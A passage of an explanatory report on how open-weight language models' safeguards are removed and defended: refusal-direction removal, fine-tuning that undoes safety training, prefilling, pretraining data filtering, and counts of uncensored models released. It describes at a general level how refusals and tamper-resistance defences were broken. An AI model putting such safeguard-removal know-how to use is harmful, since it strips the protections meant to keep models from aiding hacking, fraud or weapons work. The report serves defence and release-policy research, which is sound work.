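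The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is inexpensive, but argue that suitable text may be harder to get than computing, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of getting such text, because Li, Pan and colleagues spent the money on developing thousands of expert-written questions, which an attacker would not need. Genuinely dangerous material may well be harder to collect than the research stand-in used here, but nobody has measured how much harder.

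Training filtered models on false information as well did not improve on filtering alone. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the results to the training text. The filtered models often then scored higher on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess.

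### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. Models with circuit breakers still mostly failed, because the defence disrupts any processing of the subject, whether the information comes from training or the prompt.

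The two defences therefore cover different attacks, and models with both resisted several attacks better than models with either alone. But every model failed when the attacker fine-tuned it first and then supplied the text. On open weights, circuit breakers add little protection against an attacker willing to take both steps.

How much this matters depends on how much the model helps an attacker who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker could simply read it. A capable model might still help by explaining the document or combining it with others, which their multiple-choice test does not measure.

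Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. In other studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn technical facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to go along with a bad request needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. If so, filtering would not prevent many of the harms that refusal training covers, such as harassment and simple scams.

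Casper and colleagues similarly report in their review that removing whole areas of science has worked but removing niche topics has not. They also report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, although developers publish too little about their filters to show why. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Mistakes are also expensive, since a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

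### Claimed and independently tested fine-tuning steps

O'Brien and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues, found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid earlier methods, although some designers had claimed resistance to thousands. This discrepancy is partly due to the testing faults that Qi and colleagues found in the work on RepNoise and TAR. It also arises because steps vary in size, from a few sentences to a small book. Steps in the filtering experiment averaged about 30,000 tokens, so 10,000 of them represent far more training than 10,000 small ones. A claimed number of steps therefore means little without the amount of text.

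The 10,000 steps reported for filtering also come from the team that designed the method. The team tuned its own attacks, called the result a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and tested one subject at one model size. Casper, a member of that team, also took part in the study that broke the earlier unlearning methods and led the review that favours filtering, so the three sources are not independent. He and his colleagues did release the models, so others can attack them.

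Even so, the evidence for filtering is better than the evidence for refusal-based defences. Refusal-based defences fail after edits or unrelated training that add no knowledge, while the filtered models completely resisted unrelated training. The filtered models were somewhat less resistant on the multiple-choice test when the attacker perturbed their activations, but the same attack failed on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions. The models had no instruction or refusal training, so nobody has yet shown how a filtered chat model behaves after direction removal.

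### Follow-up work in 2026

Two later projects trained new filtered models. One, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins but not at others. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which is encouraging because the method has to work at much greater scale, though results from protein models may not apply to language models.

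*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with suppression by interrupting training on filtered text with rounds of gradient ascent on the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed more than 20 times as much as with filtering alone. Both kinds of model could eventually relearn the subject, so the added suppression only made the attack harder.

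*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences and recommends combining it with other defences. Developers' use of filtering is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes safety filters for sexual content and personal data, but the model's developers left detection of individual harms for later models.

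## What the published attacks gave attackers and defenders

Filtering the training data limits what an attacker can get out of a future model. But the major open-weight models already released typically rely on refusal training, which direction removal defeats. Since June 2024, the method has spread from a research paper to software that needs almost no expertise, so publication clearly helped people who want models without refusals. It is harder to work out how much it helped them and what defenders gained.

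### From a paper to one-command software

Arditi and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, and a tutorial on making the edit permanent appeared the same month. Brugere and colleagues credit the tutorial with popularising the method. For more than a year afterwards, using the method still required writing code and some understanding of a model's internals. In late 2025, a developer released free software that automated the whole process with a single command.

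10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed dated count of what followed. The company found 3,471 published models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, by direction removal or any other method, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, most of them made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

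| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New models with safeguards removed, per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Total publishers by the end of the period | About 640 | At least 1,055 |

The software explains much of this increase but probably not all of it. It produced 54% of the new models in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole later period, the software produced about 183 of the 338 models a month, and other methods produced about 155, still well above the earlier average of 89. An average over 22 months also would not show any growth that had already begun before the software appeared.

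People who used the software also released more models, averaging 4.6 each, compared with 3.5 for people who used an older code library to remove refusal directions and 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on data without refusals. Just under half of the software's users released only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning.

Deleting an original model does little once copies exist. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 models. These copies make the models easy to run, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies 10a Labs found.

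These figures are approximate. They count published entries, some of which may contain the same model, and GPT-5 sorted them. The search relied heavily on keywords, so it probably missed models whose publishers didn't advertise the missing safeguards. A model that its publisher calls uncensored also may not answer harmful requests well.

### Availability and documented misuse

Criminals can download models that don't refuse requests, but most people who download one may have other reasons, such as writing fiction, security research or irritation at needless refusals. To learn what people use these models for, 10a Labs examined 1,643 publicly shared applications that use or recommend them. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. General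 chatbots made up 37% of all the applications.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began in mid-2025, several months before the one-command software appeared, and 10a Labs links it to easier ways of installing models. Being able to run a modified model easily therefore seems to have mattered more to application developers than the supply of such models.

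Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for criminal use more directly in an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They identified 11,598 uncensored models by tracing how 17,104 language models and their training datasets were related. All 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored. Of the 188 AI applications they examined on the web, 52 ran on uncensored models. The services these offered included sexual role-play, hacking help and malicious code, and one application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings for uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers.

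This count includes models that never had safeguards, so it doesn't measure direction removal. The most downloaded model, with over 19 million downloads, was the first version of Mistral 7B, a base model released by its developer without moderation. Many others were made by fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues' larger total therefore can't be compared with the 3,471 models that 10a Labs found.

Neither study measures harm to victims. An application designed for fraud shows what its maker intended, but not whether anyone lost money or whether an ordinary model would have worked just as well. In AISI's hacking tests, repeating a request was enough to get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals, so some criminals may not need a modified model.

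The clearest documented misuse of modified open-weight models is in image generation, where Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those models were altered by further training, so this is not evidence about direction removal in language models.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that no one had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because models were improving quickly and nobody was tracking misuse well enough to notice a dangerous threshold in advance. Some misuse may never be recorded, since developers cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

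### What attackers gained over fine-tuning

Attackers could already remove safeguards with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing and used about 100 training examples to make other models comply with harmful requests. Another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's paid fine-tuning service.

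Arditi and colleagues put the cost of direction removal at under $5 for a model of the same size. The earlier figure was $200, which was already too low to stop many serious criminals. The more important change was that attackers needed less skill and preparation, since direction removal requires no examples of harmful answers.

Someone with working software can also easily apply the method to each new model soon after release, which may be why its users publish more models than people who fine-tune do. Publication therefore probably helped mainly by letting more people do what skilled people could already do.

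People who download a ready-made modified model still need the computing power to run it, and most don't have enough for the largest models. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the research organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

In the 10a Labs figures, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the published entries, because they run on a laptop or home graphics card. The people who gained most from easier direction removal have mainly used models far less capable than the best open ones. This could change as small models improve or hardware gets cheaper.

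Direction removal also can't teach a model knowledge it never learned, which fine-tuning on specialist material can do. Fine-tuning, the older method, therefore still sets the upper limit on what someone with enough data and money can get from open weights.

### What attackers learned from the retests

Most researchers who broke the published defences used attacks that already existed. Qi and colleagues defeated RepNoise and TAR with fine-tuning, mainly by running it more carefully. Kuo and colleagues beat SEAM, and to a lesser extent TAR, with direction removal and prefilling. They describe both methods as well known but never systematically tested against these safeguards. An attacker could have tried these methods without reading either paper.

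The attacks also broke defences on research versions of models that anyone could already download without those defences. Someone who wants Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests can start with the ordinary model, so knowing how to break the circuit-breaker version is almost no help to them. The results would be more useful to attackers if a developer released a powerful model with one of these defences built in and published no unprotected version. Attackers would then know where to start, though the developer could use the same results to fix the defence.

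Some of the published work did give attackers new abilities. Łucki and colleagues used direction removal to restore knowledge that unlearning had hidden, and Abbas and colleagues found that a direction taken from a LAT model could work better for attacking the undefended original. Newer attacks also remove several directions at once. Most people who remove safeguards don't need these techniques, because the standard edit already works on ordinary models.

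### What defenders gained

The clearest gain was that claims developers might have relied on were withdrawn or narrowed. TAR's designers reduced their claim of resistance from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds, and tampering tests showed that circuit breakers hid hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who trusted the earlier results could have released a model with much more hazardous knowledge than intended.

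These findings have affected advice on releasing models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites Qi and colleagues in warning that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. It recommends that developers state wider uncertainty about the remaining risk when they plan to release weights. It also recommends full release under standard measures only when the risk would be broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions of the model.

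Defenders also have shared ways to test models. TamperBench and the INSEP comparison let researchers run the same attacks on many defences, and Casper and colleagues mention another toolkit that measures the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards. According to the framework, research with that toolkit shows that the gap grows with model size. A larger model knows more, so its refusals hold back more. Developers can therefore estimate before training how much they will rely on safeguards that attackers can remove.

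No toolkit yet covers every kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues write that the changes researchers have barely tested against tamper-resistant training include pruning, compression, merging with other models and copying a model's abilities into a new one. They also worry that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well on the tests they choose.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

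A developer who tests how dangerous a model is without its refusals doesn't need to know whether they will last. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent that writes and runs code to solve "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous ability.

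The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This is better evidence for a release decision than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its estimate should have been fairly cautious at the time. But the company was testing its own product, and the result applies to the methods available in 2025. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, can take it well beyond its advertised ability. Attackers can apply such methods,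 when discovered later, to weights they already have.

The comparison with existing open models also measures only marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. Suppose each new open model helps an attacker 5% more than the last. Each developer could fairly say that its own release changed little. After ten releases, though, the help available would have grown by

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 0.63$$

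or 63%. A developer could catch this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline from several years earlier. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly served this purpose, because it used a level of ability that the company had already judged acceptable.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, published in March 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI now calls this kind of test a necessary step.

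Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives defenders time and lets a developer change its mind at any stage before the last. The framework's description of the release comes from its own developer and gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how demanding the evaluations were.

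Developers who test carefully also can't control what others publish. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that one company could judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another published a similar one with minimal evaluation. They proposed tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, but in 2025 the industry had no common standard for assigning models to tiers.

### What researchers chose to publish

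Researchers in this cycle differed in what they released. The team behind circuit breakers released its code and the defended versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, but not the weights of Cygnet. Scale AI's researchers published material from their human testers' successful conversations but withheld sensitive parts. Brugere and colleagues described INSEP in detail but released neither the defended models nor the ones they had attacked. They also withheld the harmful requests they had generated by paraphrasing and translating public datasets.

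Brugere and colleagues explicitly defend publishing their results. They argue that they measured an existing threat rather than creating a new one, because they used only attacks that were already public and direction removal was already available as one-click software. They accept that reporting which defences fail gives attackers some help in choosing targets, but they think withholding the results would be worse, because developers would keep relying on defences that don't work. They were also careful with examples, and the only harmful answer they quote is about stealing ornaments from a neighbour's lawn.

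There is a serious case for restraint in publishing attacks on open-weight models. In ordinary computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw can tell the maker privately and wait for a repair before publishing. With open weights there may be no repair to wait for, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and two years of work on direction removal has not produced a defence that independent testers have confirmed. Publishing an attack can therefore permanently expose the refusal-trained models already in circulation.

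The argument that an attack is already public also gets easier to make with each paper, because researchers can cite the earlier ones. Publishing a slightly better attack or releasing a slightly better model adds little to what exists, but these small additions accumulate.

Restraint in publishing seems most justified for packaged software and ready-made modified models. About 17 months passed between the refusal-direction paper and the one-command software, and the number of publishers rose quickly only after the software appeared. This suggests that a lack of skill was still holding some people back after the paper and the tutorial. The case against publishing the finding itself is weaker. It rests on comparing two averages, so someone else would probably have found it soon, and defenders needed it to design and test ReFAT, ART and INSEP.

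A defended Llama 3 8B is no more dangerous than the ordinary version, which anyone can download, apart from unusual cases like the one Abbas and colleagues found. Releasing it lets outsiders test the defence properly, as they did with circuit breakers and TAR. INSEP's designers gave up most of that benefit. Withholding attacked models and harmful outputs hinders research much less than withholding defended models, because other researchers can usually check the results of an attack without them.

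### What official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that open-weight models help research and innovation but that their safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models. It treats releasing a model's weights as irreversible and finds that major open releases since January 2025 have narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. It describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, but warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

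The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises that report as also concluding that training safeguards to resist tampering looks promising but has so far proved hard to do robustly, and that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The report leaves open whether some open models should have to meet special requirements, and who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

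According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had taken a similar position in 2024, concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if models became more capable.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the product of a May meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, identifies careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It reports that tamper-resistant unlearning has generally struggled, and that independent tests found it resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. It also notes that developers still rarely test how dangerous their models become after malicious fine-tuning, and that researchers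 don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Casper, whose review supplied the figure of several hundred steps, was also a lead writer of the Singapore document and gave feedback on the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. The agreement among these sources should therefore not count as several independent judgements, although their conclusions match the outside tests of TAR and circuit breakers.

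The Singapore document does not treat any of these safeguards as sufficient, and it advises that society cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public. It gives high priority to measures that work regardless of what a model outputs. These include finding and fixing software flaws faster to protect against hacking, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a person with a dangerous biological design would still have trouble making it.
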